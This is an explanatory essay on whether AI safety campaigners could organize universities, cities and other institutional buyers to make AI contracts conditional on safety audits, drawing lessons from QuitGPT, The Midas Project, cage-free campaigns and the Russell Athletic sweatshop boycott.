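# Could AI safety activists organize universities, cities, pension funds and employers to buy AI only on safety conditions?

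## What would a coalition of institutional AI buyers be?

A coalition of institutional AI buyers would be a group of universities, city governments, pension funds or large employers that agree to buy AI only from suppliers that meet the same conditions. An institutional buyer is an organization that buys AI for many users under a contract. The conditions here concern severe risks from advanced AI, such as people losing control of a very capable system or someone using one to make a weapon. Most of these contracts are for AI that runs on models from one of a handful of frontier AI developers ("developers" for short), the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini).

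A buyer coalition is a group of institutional buyers that agree on common purchasing conditions, which are things a supplier must do or disclose to win or keep a contract. Grassroots AI safety groups, meaning volunteer or small non-profit groups that campaign in public over severe risks from advanced AI, could try to persuade buyers to form one, but they have attempted little of this so far. A coalition's chances depend a good deal on how institutions buy AI, which is less orderly than one might expect.

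### What institutions buy

The most visible purchase is a subscription for staff and students. California State University, OpenAI's largest partner in higher education, renewed its ChatGPT contract in May 2026 at $13 million a year for three years, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI* (2026). The contract covers more than 470,000 students and 63,000 faculty and staff, at about $24 per person a year. The University of Colorado pays $2 million a year for up to 100,000 users, or $20 each, according to Axios' *CU signs $2M OpenAI deal for ChatGPT access* (2026). Smaller purchases cost more per person. A staff license at UC Davis costs $144 a year, according to the university's *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*. It includes unlimited use of the basic models and 100 credits a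 week for advanced models, coding help and extra research queries.

Institutions also pay for access to the models themselves, usually by the amount they use, so their own software can send text to a model and get an answer back. Internet2, a technology consortium of US universities, offers its members a gateway service for connecting campus software to models.

Institutions also buy a good deal of AI inside other products. *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes state governments acquiring AI when they renew older technology contracts, because the software now has AI features. The buyer then has a contract with the software company but none with the developer of the underlying model, so it would have to impose any condition on the developer's conduct through the software company.

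### How a purchase runs

Procurement is how an organization chooses suppliers, negotiates terms and signs contracts. Public procurement equals about 12% of GDP in OECD member countries, according to the OECD's *What is Public Procurement?* The closest study of everyday AI procurement is *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), for which Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024.

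A full purchase starts with a need, such as a chatbot to answer residents' questions. The buyer issues a tender, in the US often called a "request for proposals", which sets out its requirements and invites suppliers to bid. The buyer then evaluates the bids. In one of the seven cities, ten employees each scored every bid from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then met to compare scores and pick three bidders for a live demonstration. The buyer and the winner sign a contract, often based on a template from one side's lawyers. Near the end of the contract's term, the buyer renews, renegotiates or leaves.

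A buyer could set a safety condition at any of these stages. If safety earns points in the evaluation, a bidder can score zero on safety and still win on price. If the tender makes safety a minimum requirement, the buyer must reject any bidder that fails it, whatever the price. A contract clause lets the buyer enforce the condition after signing.

Contract terms change at renewal, though the supplier may be the one changing them. When the Davis license was renewed, its price fell from $240 to $144, and the new agreement added daily usage limits, which OpenAI had introduced for education customers generally. The University of Connecticut told its staff, in UConn ITS's *Upcoming Changes to ChatGPT Edu Subscriptions* (2026), that OpenAI had notified it of a switch from a flat price to a subscription plus usage charges, and that it was working out how to budget for this. One university will struggle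 to change standard terms like these, but a change that several universities win might well spread to the rest.

Much buying skips these steps. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities mostly acquire AI without a formal tender. Employees use free tools, pay with a purchasing card for anything under a dollar threshold, or "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated. In such cases the city often accepts the supplier's terms unchanged. The evidence for how most cities buy AI is thin, because the interviews covered only seven cities, most of them fairly large, and predate the big university subscriptions of 2026. Still, Kim and Kesari found a similar reliance on standard terms in the contracts that governments do sign. They analyzed state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate, while 5.3% dealt with transparency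 and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

### Boycotts, shareholders and regulators

A coalition of institutional buyers differs from a consumer boycott, in which individuals stop spending their own money. The QuitGPT campaign, for example, asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. When an institution buys AI, one decision covers thousands of users and the buyer puts its demands in writing, but the officials who decide are spending other people's money and have to justify how they spend it.

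Shareholder campaigns use the power of ownership, through votes and resolutions at company meetings. Pension funds could join both a shareholder campaign and a buyers' coalition, since they hold shares in technology companies and also buy software for their own staff. The coalition would use only their purchases, which are usually much smaller than their shareholdings.

Unlike regulation, which binds every company in a jurisdiction, a purchasing condition binds only suppliers that want the contract, and it lapses when the contract does. The advantage of a purchasing condition is speed. The Federation of American Scientists publication describes contract language as a fairly low-friction tool that needs no new AI legislation. But several of the city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed resented having to bargain for basic things, such as learning how a supplier would use residents'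 data, that they thought the law should require of every seller.

### What the campaigners want

Activists' demands range from better testing to a complete stop. The Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns against individual AI companies, was founded to make the least responsible ones catch up with industry practice, including risk evaluations and safety reviews before release. It contrasted this goal with demands for a worldwide moratorium.

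PauseAI (2024) makes that larger demand. It wants no further training of models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It also wants an international agency to approve large training runs. Hundreds of its supporters marched through London in November 2026 to call for a pause, according to Anadolu Agency's Albanian-language report *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. In the US, activists across 50 cities and college campuses joined a walkout on October 20, 2026 for a freeze on AI development and new federal rules, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). About two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. The walkout's organizers are a broader alliance than the AI safety groups. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to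 Freeze AI* lists climate organizations, a nurses' union and the group Stop the AI Race among its partners, and its complaints include lost jobs, surveillance and the danger to human life.

Purchasing conditions suit the modest end of this range far better. A university can ask a supplier for an audit while it goes on using the product, but it can hardly make a chatbot subscription conditional on a halt in AI development. PauseAI itself does not expect a company to risk its competitive position with a long pause while rivals carry on, and a customer's request would not change that. For groups that want a halt, a buyer coalition could therefore be at most a step towards one, and some of their members may think it a distraction.

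### Ten universities with contracts to renew

Suppose ten universities each pay the same AI developer $500,000 a year for subscriptions, and all ten contracts end in the second half of 2027. The developer already publishes a safety framework, which sets out how it will test its models and what it will do if a test shows serious danger. Campaigners on each campus want a yearly external audit, in which a body outside the developer's control checks whether the developer followed its framework, and they want the developer to publish the result. The universities could act together on this demand at four levels.

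The buyers might only share information. Procurement staff at one university would tell the others what price they pay, which clauses they requested and how the developer answered questions about audits. Each university would still negotiate alone, and a developer that refused the clauses would face no consequence. Universities already share information like this. Anthropic's entry in Internet2's *Expanding AI Access for Research and Education* began a joint evaluation of Claude against members' technical, security and compliance priorities, and the Internet2 AI community also exchanges information about systems that campuses have built.

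At the next level, the ten universities use a common clause: each puts the same paragraph about the audit into its own contract. The developer's lawyers have one text to consider, and one audit would satisfy every customer. Polsky and Doty argue in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (2024) that technology companies do not want to meet one standard in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco, so common terms suit sellers as well as buyers. That seems right for an audit of the whole developer, which it cannot sensibly carry out for only some customers. It is a prediction, though, and Doty worked for the city of San José, which leads the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that publishes shared AI contract clauses. If the developer strikes out the paragraph, however, each university has to decide alone what to do, and perhaps seven of the ten sign without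 it.

Or the ten could buy together, with one tender and one contract worth $5 million a year. Public bodies often do this through cooperative purchasing, in which many of them can use the same contract. The National Lieutenant Governors Association (NLGA, 2026) cites an estimate that US state and local governments will spend more than $61 billion this way in 2026, a little over 1% of their total spending. NASPO ValuePoint runs such contracts for the states. E&I, a purchasing cooperative, has one for "Generative AI Solutions" that universities can use from 2026 through 2030.

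The buyers would then need to negotiate the audit clause only once. But institutions usually buy together to save money and staff time, and a joint contract need not contain any safety condition. Kim and Kesari also warn that it can lock many governments into the same terms, so a missing clause would affect all of them. The supplier that signs may also not be the AI's developer. DLT Solutions, one of the suppliers under the E&I contract, provides other companies' AI products, and such a firm's promise about audits is worth little unless the developer has made the same promise to it.

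The most demanding level is a pledge that none of the ten will buy from a developer that refuses the audit. Only this pledge puts all ten contracts at risk if the developer refuses. The pledge's force depends on each side's outside option, meaning what it can do if they reach no deal. The universities might turn to a rival that accepts the audit, run a system of their own, or go without. The developer might keep many of the users even without the contracts. According to the University of Colorado's *ChatGPT Edu soon to be available for eligible CU faculty*, ChatGPT was already the AI tool that most individuals at Colorado had adopted before the university signed. Some of them would presumably go back to personal accounts.

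The ten become a buyer coalition when they agree on the audit. Sharing information or buying jointly for a lower price does not by itself make them one.

### From a campaign to lower risk

For any of this to reduce the danger that the campaigners worry about, five things have to happen, each depending on the one before.

1. **Activists persuade institutions.** People with authority over the purchase must come to want the condition, and in time. California State faculty petitioned against the OpenAI contract in January 2026, mainly over its suitability for education, and the university renewed it in May. Hyson (2026), in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*, reported students protesting in October, with well over two years still to run. At the University of California, faculty leaders complained that they heard of the final decision on a systemwide OpenAI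 deal one hour before the announcement, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). That announcement came three days after California's attorney general had sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to secure its models.

2. **Institutions agree on a condition.** They need the same wording, and contracts that come up close enough together for joint action to mean something. Real contracts do not line up like the invented ten. The University of California's agreement ends on December 1, 2027, while California State's should run until about the middle of 2029.

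3. **The condition reaches the contract.** The purchase must go through a negotiation, the buyer's lawyers must keep the clause in when the supplier objects, and the clause must bind the company that actually trains the model.

4. **The developer complies.** It must expect refusal to cost more than compliance, and buyers must be able to tell whether it has complied. The University of California's deal is worth $1.2 million a year, which is very little to a company of OpenAI's size. City employees told Johnson and colleagues of many suppliers that withheld even basic information, often by calling it proprietary, although a few cities did walk away from such suppliers.

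5. **Compliance lowers risk.** The condition must change how the developer handles the models that could do severe harm, and change it beyond what the developer would have done anyway. A clause about the chatbot that students use may leave untouched a stronger model that the developer runs only in-house.

A chain like this can easily fail because every link has to hold. If each link had a 50% chance of holding once the previous one had, all five would hold about 3% of the time; at 80% each, they would hold about a third of the time. These probabilities are only illustrative, and they leave out ways a campaign could achieve something without all five links. A developer that expects its customers to ask for audits might commission one before any contract requires it, and a written refusal to ten universities would be useful to campaigners when they next talk to legislators.

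## What have AI safety groups tried with AI customers so far?

AI safety groups have tried petitions, marches, hunger strikes and public scorecards, nearly all aimed at AI companies or governments. No group is known to have asked an institutional buyer to put a safety condition in an AI contract. The founder of The Midas Project came closest in 2024, arguing that companies that sell to large institutions are easier to pressure than they look. The largest campaign among AI customers, QuitGPT, focused on individuals and began over grievances other than safety.

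### A method from animal welfare

In 2023 Jamie Harris, a researcher who had studied several social movements, argued that AI safety lacked the kind of group that had done very well for farm animals by getting companies to change their policies. Animal advocates had won about 3,000 corporate policies in ten years. Some groups worked closely with food companies, while others, such as The Humane League, were ready to run protests and petitions against companies that refused. Harris also pointed to death penalty opponents, who had disrupted the supply of lethal injection drugs, and to pressure campaigns that probably hastened Starbucks' move into Fair Trade coffee.

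Harris wanted a non-profit that would fall between AI safety's expert institutes and its small protest groups, such as PauseAI. Its permanent, full-time staff would keep up pressure on particular AI companies, starting with friendly meetings and going public if those failed. Harris did not discuss reaching the companies through their institutional customers.

Tyler Johnston, who had just left The Humane League's corporate campaigns to explore the same idea, doubted whether any campaign could hurt an AI company more than falling behind its rivals would. Johnston also thought campaigners had little specific to ask for. A food company can promise to meet a published cage-free standard, but nobody had settled what an AI audit should cover, who should do it or which models it should apply to. Johnston expected companies to make vague promises happily but to be reluctant to make precise ones.

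Animal groups had faced a similar problem when they wanted slower-growing chickens but did not know which breeds were best. They got companies to promise to use whichever breeds a named certifier approved after finishing its research. Johnston wished for a similar certifier of AI tests. A purchasing contract could likewise require whichever tests a certifier later approved, if buyers and developers both trusted the certifier.

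### The campaign against Cognition

Despite the doubts, Johnston opened The Midas Project's first campaign on June 13, 2024 (Johnston, 2024, *Announcing The Midas Project*). Its target was Cognition, a startup worth about $2 billion that makes Devin, a software agent that can browse the web and write and run code on its own. Johnston could find no safety policy from Cognition, and the company had not answered the group's emails. The campaign demanded that Cognition adopt a policy on testing for dangerous capabilities, as nearly all the leading AI companies already had.

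One commenter asked why the group had picked a company that builds on other companies' models, when the worst risks come from the firms that train those models. Johnston largely agreed about the risks but wanted to start with a target small enough to beat. Animal groups had begun by getting foie gras off local restaurant menus before campaigning against McDonald's.

Cognition was able to ignore most of the campaign. It published an acceptable use policy, which normally lists what customers may not do with a product and is much weaker than a commitment to test for danger. In a funding appeal late that year, The Midas Project admitted that it had a "weak track record" on its main goals. Johnston blamed the group's limited reputation and thought such campaigns need a critical mass before a company takes them seriously.

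That seems a fair reading, since Johnston was the only full-time employee, had worked with less than $25,000, and had about 60 users on the group's platform for online activism. We can learn little from a failure on that scale about what a well-funded campaign would do. The campaign also hardly tested pressure through customers. In its announcement, the group asked supporters to sign a petition, share posts, donate and volunteer. Some volunteers were to email and call "specific stakeholders", who may have included Cognition's customers.

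The group has since moved away from campaigns of this kind. In 2025 Johnston graded the safety frameworks that sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul, and found both compliance and quality much worse than hoped. Many people had expected companies to compete on safety to win public trust, but Johnston saw little urgency to do so. Customers who asked for better frameworks before signing contracts would give companies a reason to compete, but the group took its findings to audiences other than customers. It organized an open letter to OpenAI with more than 10,000 signatures and published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of concerns about how the company is run.

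Johnston also set up a form for writing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. The reasoning was that these officials have to care what the public thinks and rarely hear from grassroots campaigns, so a few thoughtful letters might influence them a lot. Letters might have a similar effect on a university's purchasing office, which presumably gets very little mail about AI safety.

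The Midas Project now calls itself a watchdog, but it lists customers, alongside employees and civil-society allies, among the people it mobilizes when a company backtracks on its promises. Its work has caused Johnston some trouble. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* describes a man arriving at Johnston's home in August 2025 to serve legal documents, at a time when several non-profits critical of OpenAI were receiving subpoenas.

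### The argument from food service

A commenter on The Midas Project's announcement of its Cognition campaign raised an objection that is useful for anyone thinking about institutional buyers. The commenter believed that animal campaigns had changed only companies that sell to the public, and that the method might fail with a coding agent, which looked more like a product for other businesses. The commenter thought AI companies cared more about losing staff and future regulation than about their public image, and suggested focusing on employees, policymakers and investors.

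Johnston replied that animal groups had been most successful with food-service providers, which supply meals to institutions. These providers have few customers, so they face a serious threat if a hospital or university might move a multi-million dollar contract to a competitor with better animal welfare. Johnston thought the same might be true of technology companies.

The commenter objected that the real target in such a case is the hospital, which does deal with the public. Johnston disagreed about the word "target" but largely agreed that universities and hospitals care how their suppliers treat animals partly because their students and clients care. So students press the university and the university presses the supplier, which is the route a buyer coalition would use. Johnston added that Chicken Watch, which tracks companies' animal welfare pledges, listed 586 commitments from food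 manufacturers and 60 from distributors, and the commenter conceded.

The concession was perhaps too quick. The counts show that companies with little public profile sign pledges, but not that fear of losing a large contract made them sign. Some of the manufacturers also sell under their own brands, as Johnston pointed out. Neither count covers food-service providers, the sector the argument was about. The claim about food service is supported by Johnston's own experience of these campaigns, which is some evidence, but only one campaigner's account.

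The evidence that companies keep such pledges is better. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the campaigns, reported in 2023 that almost 1,000 companies had gone cage-free, or 88% of those that had promised to do so by the end of 2022. The figure excludes pledges with later deadlines and combines food service with supermarkets and restaurants. In 2024, Johnston still called the eventual compliance rate an open question. Even so, the 88% figure suggests that precise pledges with deadlines often lead to real change.

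The cage-free campaigns' work with students and universities carries over to AI quite well, because the institutions are the same and some of their students already object to AI contracts. It is more doubtful that the financial pressure would carry over. A food-service provider may depend on a few dozen large clients, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and would lose little if one university left. The demands also differ, since a caterer goes cage-free by buying different eggs, while an AI developer that accepts an audit has to let outsiders examine its work.

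### QuitGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, has reached far more people than any AI safety group. It started in early 2026, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had donated millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports President Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* lists government AI contracts, including work for immigration enforcement, as the campaign's other original complaint. QuitGPT at first promised to end the boycott once OpenAI's executives stopped all donations to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections.

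The QuitGPT campaign grew quickly after February 28, when OpenAI agreed to put its models on the US military's classified networks. Farrant reported in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had just refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access. The campaign then also demanded that OpenAI refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, which kill without human oversight.

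Only QuitGPT's weapons demand comes close to AI safety groups' concerns. The campaign makes no demands about how OpenAI tests its models, how fast it develops them or who audits the company. Its organizers say they are not against AI, and they sent people to Claude and Gemini, whose makers are racing to build the same kind of system. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US has criticized people in AI safety for sorting companies into "good guys" and "bad guys" in this way, because he thinks all the frontier companies endanger everyone. QuitGPT is evidence about what customer pressure can do to an AI company, but it is only marginally AI safety activism.

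The campaign's own figures rose quickly. TechRadar reported 17,000 pledges in February. Later that month, Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* warned that nobody had verified the number in its title. Farrant reported 1.5 million at the start of March. Within about a week the campaign claimed 2.5 million, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, and by June 10 it claimed four million, according to Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

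A footnote on QuitGPT's site in mid-February explained that the total included anyone who had shared the boycott on social media or joined on the site, so these figures are not counts of people who stopped paying. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, the organizers claimed 4.5 million participants but estimated that they had directly caused only some 200,000 cancelled subscriptions. Psst.org, a non-profit that helps tech workers disclose information, did not verify either figure. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time of the Pentagon deal, so 4.5 million would be about 0.5% of them. The organizers also claimed to have reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, which is hard to assess because its shares did not trade on a stock exchange.

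If the figure of 200,000 cancellations is right, they would cost OpenAI $48 million a year at $20 a month each, more than three times what California State University pays. An individual subscriber pays $240 a year, about ten times the roughly $24 the university pays per person, so OpenAI loses far more revenue when an individual subscriber leaves than when it loses one university user.

Independent data from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, show that US uninstalls of ChatGPT jumped 295% in one day on February 28, according to Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. The organizers' own figure was almost 600%. The number of Americans using the app fell 13% that day and another 5% the next, but this left it only 2% below the previous week. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) cites Sensor Tower figures showing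 that uninstalls were still 413% above the previous year in March and 132% above in April.

Some of that increase would have come anyway if ChatGPT had more users than a year earlier. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and many of those who deleted it had probably never paid. The data also can't separate QuitGPT's influence from that of the news itself, which would have put off some users without any campaign. They do show a large, sudden reaction to one company's decision, just after a well-known rival had done the opposite. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later called the Pentagon deal "opportunistic and sloppy". The organizers were still pressing their demands when they spoke to Psst.org.

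Institutions were a minor part of QuitGPT's campaign. The organizers told Psst.org that they had people at Harvard, Stanford, Columbia and several other universities, and that one supporter at the University of Edinburgh had gathered 500 signatures for cancelling an OpenAI contract worth over $1 million a year. Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh staff urge university to ditch OpenAI deal* (2026) describes an open letter with more than 350 signatures, which may be the same effort, but does not mention QuitGPT. The signatories argued that OpenAI did not meet the university's own principles on AI and procurement, citing court cases over deaths, data breaches, labor practices and military work.

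People with no link to AI safety groups have made similar appeals. The petition *Cancel ChatGPT Edu. Invest in Humans* opposes California State's contract. The technology writer Dash (2026) urged parents to challenge schools that were considering ChatGPT, because the chatbot had told children to harm themselves. The Edinburgh and California petitions ask the institutions to leave OpenAI altogether, not to set terms for staying.

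QuitGPT's organizers have since turned to elections. Their *Bleeding the Future* presents a coalition of more than 50 organizations, including the climate group Sunrise, that asks politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Brockman and other technology investors. The organizers write that "there's no higher priority" than making that money toxic. They have shown that they can get dozens of organizations behind one specific pledge, which a buyer coalition would also need to do.

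### The protests of 2026

The groups that do worry mainly about catastrophic risk had a busier year than before, but their crowds were modest. In March, protesters under the name Stop the AI Race gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the turnout between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, spoke there. One demand of such protests is that AI companies' chief executives commit to a pause if all the others do the same. The October rally outside OpenAI's office was smaller, and the London march in November was probably larger.

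Elmore has suggested that the numbers are small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports this and describes the hunger strikes of 2025, when a handful of activists tried to press the developers directly. Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office and later organized the March protest. He thought a one-day demonstration put no pressure on a company, so his approach was to come back every day and be annoying.

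Activism of this kind could make some buyers nervous. In April police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on Altman's house who had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation, and it forbids its members from doing anything illegal. Still, a university procurement officer might prefer to hear about audit clauses from the university's own computer scientists than from activists.

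### Purchasing demands: none found

None of the protests or interviews included a demand about institutional purchasing. A web search for The Midas Project's name with terms for customers and procurement found no campaign aimed at buyers. No similar search was run for PauseAI or Stop AI, a smaller group that opposes superintelligent AI, so the only evidence for those two is that press coverage of them doesn't mention any such campaign. A local chapter could easily have written to its city's purchasing office without telling a reporter, but a public campaign of any size would probably have left more evidence.

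None of the groups seems to have explained why it hasn't campaigned on purchasing, but some have explained their other work. De Simone says that a pause is already popular with the American public and that PauseAI US exists to turn this support into action. He also warns against trusting the industry or letting it set the narrative. Someone who holds that view may dislike a purchasing condition because it rewards a developer for good behavior while development continues. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which quickly changed public opinion and then won in Parliament, although ending the slave trade took two decades.

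John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains AI risk to the public, came closer to the idea when he told Transformer that "we need to make unsafe AI bad for business". The article lists customers, workers, investors and voters among the people with the most leverage over large companies, but it recommends a broader public movement and does not mention contracts.

Funding is another obstacle. The Midas Project said that institutional funders found its work hard to support because it was so adversarial, which brings legal and reputational risks. Funders might object less to a campaign among buyers, because asking a university to add an audit clause is much less adversarial than shaming a company by name.

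## What did labor campaigns win through university and city purchasing?

United Students Against Sweatshops organized universities into something close to a buyer coalition and won a clear victory. In November 2009 the sportswear company Russell Athletic agreed to rehire 1,200 workers from a factory it had closed in Honduras, after about a hundred universities stopped letting it make clothes with their logos. The student group had spent a decade getting labor standards into the universities' contracts. As with the cage-free campaigns, the methods carry over to AI better than the bargaining position does, because the universities controlled the rights to their logos, which clothing companies could not get elsewhere.

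### From sit-ins to license terms

Universities control the use of their names and logos, and they let clothing companies, called licensees, print them on sweatshirts in return for a royalty. Augustine and Koenig (2010), in *Russell Athletic Tries to Keep the Shirt on Its Back (A)*, put the usual royalty at 10% of the price that the manufacturer charges shops. A license is a contract, so a university can attach conditions to it, as it could to a contract for AI. However, a university earns money from a license and spends money on AI.

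The student movement began in 1997 among organizers and student interns at UNITE, a garment workers' union, according to Krupat (2002), in *Rethinking the Sweatshop*. That September, Duke University students told their president that companies making Duke clothing had to respect workers' rights. Waging Nonviolence's *Industrial disasters and student activism* (2013) recounts that many months of negotiation produced a draft code of conduct. When the agreement seemed in danger a year later, students occupied the lobby of the president's office for 31 hours, and Duke made a firm commitment. Students held sit-ins on six campuses in a single semester, the longest lasting 226 hours, according to an account from the time on the Marxists Internet Archive.

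The early codes were weak. A student leader wrote in the Carnegie Council's *Speaking with a Unified Voice* (2000) that most left out women's rights, the right to organize, a living wage and the publication of factory addresses. Administrators had called most of these unrealistic and said nobody could calculate a living wage. Students responded with more sit-ins and rallies.

Labor campaigns needed factory addresses because nobody can inspect a factory without knowing where it is. Students at the University of Michigan started by demanding disclosure, and occupied the president's office in March 1999. The president immediately agreed in principle. Nike, which had resisted, disclosed its factories before the end of the year, according to Truthout's *Industrial Disasters and Student Activism*. The demand was modest enough for a company to meet quickly, and anyone could check the result. A comparable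 first request to an AI developer might be a list of the models behind a university's subscription, with the safety test results for each.

### A monitor that universities pay for

Michigan wrote a code of conduct for its more than 700 licensees but found it hard to check whether they followed it. In early 2001 it provisionally joined two new outside monitors.

The Fair Labor Association grew out of a partnership set up under President Clinton, and its members include both clothing companies and universities. It sent outside auditors to about 5% of its members' factories each year. Many students thought it was too close to the industry, and students at Tulane demanded that their university leave it.

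United Students Against Sweatshops built the Worker Rights Consortium as the alternative. The consortium mainly investigates complaints from workers. According to the consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), university administrators, the student group and labor rights experts each hold six of the 18 board seats, and companies hold none. It takes no money from companies or unions. A university that joins must adopt a code and work to put it into its contracts, ask licensees for a list of their factories every quarter, and pay a fee of 1% of its licensing income, with a minimum of $1,500 and a maximum of $50,000.

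This arrangement has lasted and costs universities little. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Affiliate Institutions* lists 146 colleges and universities, down from about 175 in 2008. The consortium collected $1.68 million in membership dues in 2024, about half its revenue, according to Impala's *Worker Rights Consortium Inc* (2026). That is roughly $11,500 per university. The Fair Labor Association's revenue that year was $11.5 million, according to ProPublica's *Fair Labor Association*, more than three times the consortium's.

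About a hundred universities could fund a small independent investigator of AI developers at little cost to each. It is less clear whether an organization that small could do the job. Interviewing garment workers takes patience and local contacts, but testing a frontier model also takes scarce technical staff and the developer's cooperation.

### Russell Athletic in Honduras

Russell, a subsidiary of Fruit of the Loom, ranked ninth among sellers of college clothing in 2007–08. It first came into conflict with universities in 2007, when it fired 145 workers at two Honduran factories where they were forming unions. Russell denied the Worker Rights Consortium's findings and called them biased. Under pressure from universities, it commissioned a second investigation through the Fair Labor Association, which reached the same conclusion. By then, several universities had suspended or ended its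 license. Russell paid 142 of the workers their lost wages and offered all 145 their jobs back, and 62 accepted the offer (Worker Rights Consortium, 2008).

The remedy did not last. On October 8, 2008, five days after the union at the larger factory had declared a deadlock in pay talks, Russell announced it would close the factory. The company's final offer had been a raise of 16 cents a day over three years. The factory employed about 1,800 people then, though accounts of the closure put the number of jobs lost at 1,200.

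The consortium interviewed 59 workers away from the factory, along with three supervisors, and published its report on November 7. Workers recalled managers telling them that "this factory is going to close because of the union", and they had overheard the company's chief negotiator say he would rather close the plant than go to mediation. The consortium concluded that hostility to the union was a significant factor in the closure and called on Russell to reverse the decision.

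The Fair Labor Association took until late January. Its first consultant studied documents at Fruit of the Loom's headquarters and found a sound financial case for closing the plant, because demand for fleece had collapsed. Its second, an auditing firm, spoke to 77 workers but relied mainly on written records, such as formal complaints and signed minutes, and found almost nothing. After labor groups objected, the association sent a law professor, who pointed out that managers were very unlikely to put such threats in writing and concluded that the union had been a significant reason for the closure. The association still judged the closure "principally a business matter".

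Both monitors could have been right, because a company can close a factory mainly to save money and partly to get rid of a union. The consortium treated the codes as broken if hostility to the union was a significant factor, even if there were other reasons, and by that test Russell had broken them. A clause about AI safety would need to define a breach just as carefully, because "the developer followed its safety framework in all material respects" and "the developer departed from its framework in one significant way" might both be fair descriptions of the same year.

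Universities mostly acted on the consortium's view. Michigan's advisory committee waited for the second report, and in February Michigan became the twelfth university to end its license (article reposted in the Worker Rights Consortium's *NY Times, BusinessWeek, and Chronicle Stories on Russell Case*, 2009). The University of Washington cited both monitors in its letter to Russell (UW News, *UW terminates licensing agreement with apparel maker Russell Corporation*, 2009). By the summer, more than 80 universities had dropped the company (Columbia Magazine, *Universities’ Boycott Wins Garment Workers Right to Unionize*). By the time of the settlement, the total was nearly 100 according to the Los Angeles Times (2016) and more than 100 according to the Worker Rights Consortium.

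Russell signed agreements with the union and the consortium on November 14, 2009, thirteen months after announcing the closure. It promised to open a unionized factory nearby, offer jobs to all the former workers and pay them substantial compensation. It also agreed to let union representatives into every Fruit of the Loom factory in Honduras and to stay neutral when workers decided whether to unionize. Two weeks later the consortium told universities that Russell was again complying with their codes in Honduras, according to *WRC Update* by Nova (2009), who ran the consortium.

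Russell largely kept these promises. When it signed a union contract at the new factory in May 2011, about 200 of the original workers were still waiting for jobs, and Russell agreed in the contract to hire them too, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *Russell and Union Sign Collective Bargaining Agreement*.

The boycott cost the universities little. Michigan earned $83,476 of its $5.5 million in licensing income from Russell in 2008. The University of Minnesota gave up a license worth about $26,000 a year, according to MPR News' *U of M cuts ties to Russell Athletic over workers rights* (2009).

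It is harder to say how much the lost licenses cost Russell. College clothing brought in $28 million in 2005, about 2% of the company's revenue, but by 2008 the licensing business was growing quickly, and Russell's president saw it as one of the company's best opportunities. *Labor Fight Ends in Win for Students* (Greenhouse 2009) reported that students also picketed the NBA finals, went to Warren Buffett's door (his company, Berkshire Hathaway, owns Fruit of the Loom) and helped arrange a critical letter from 65 members of Congress. The union ran its own campaign for a year. The lost licenses were probably essential, because the rest of the campaign could cite a hundred official judgments against the company. But the threat to 2% of revenue would hardly have been enough without the publicity.

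This time the students didn't need sit-ins to persuade administrators, who remembered the earlier ones. Nike also seems to have learned from Russell's experience. For 18 months it refused to pay nearly $2 million owed to workers at two of its Honduran subcontractors. It settled in 2010 after one university, Wisconsin, ended its contract with Nike and Cornell threatened to do the same, according to The Nation's *Pressured by Students, Nike Agrees to Help Workers in Honduras*. Students also protested at Nike's shops, so the universities were again only part of the pressure.

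### Enforcement one factory at a time

The Worker Rights Consortium still wins cases like these. It says it has recovered $12 million in back pay for more than 20,000 workers at 19 factories since 2022 (*$12 million in back pay at 19 collegiate factories*, 2024). That is about $4 million a year, slightly more than the consortium spends. According to its *$4 Million Secured for Workers at Collegiate Supplier*, a factory in Honduras with about 300 workers had planned to close without paying an estimated $4 million in severance, but paid in full after the consortium stepped in.

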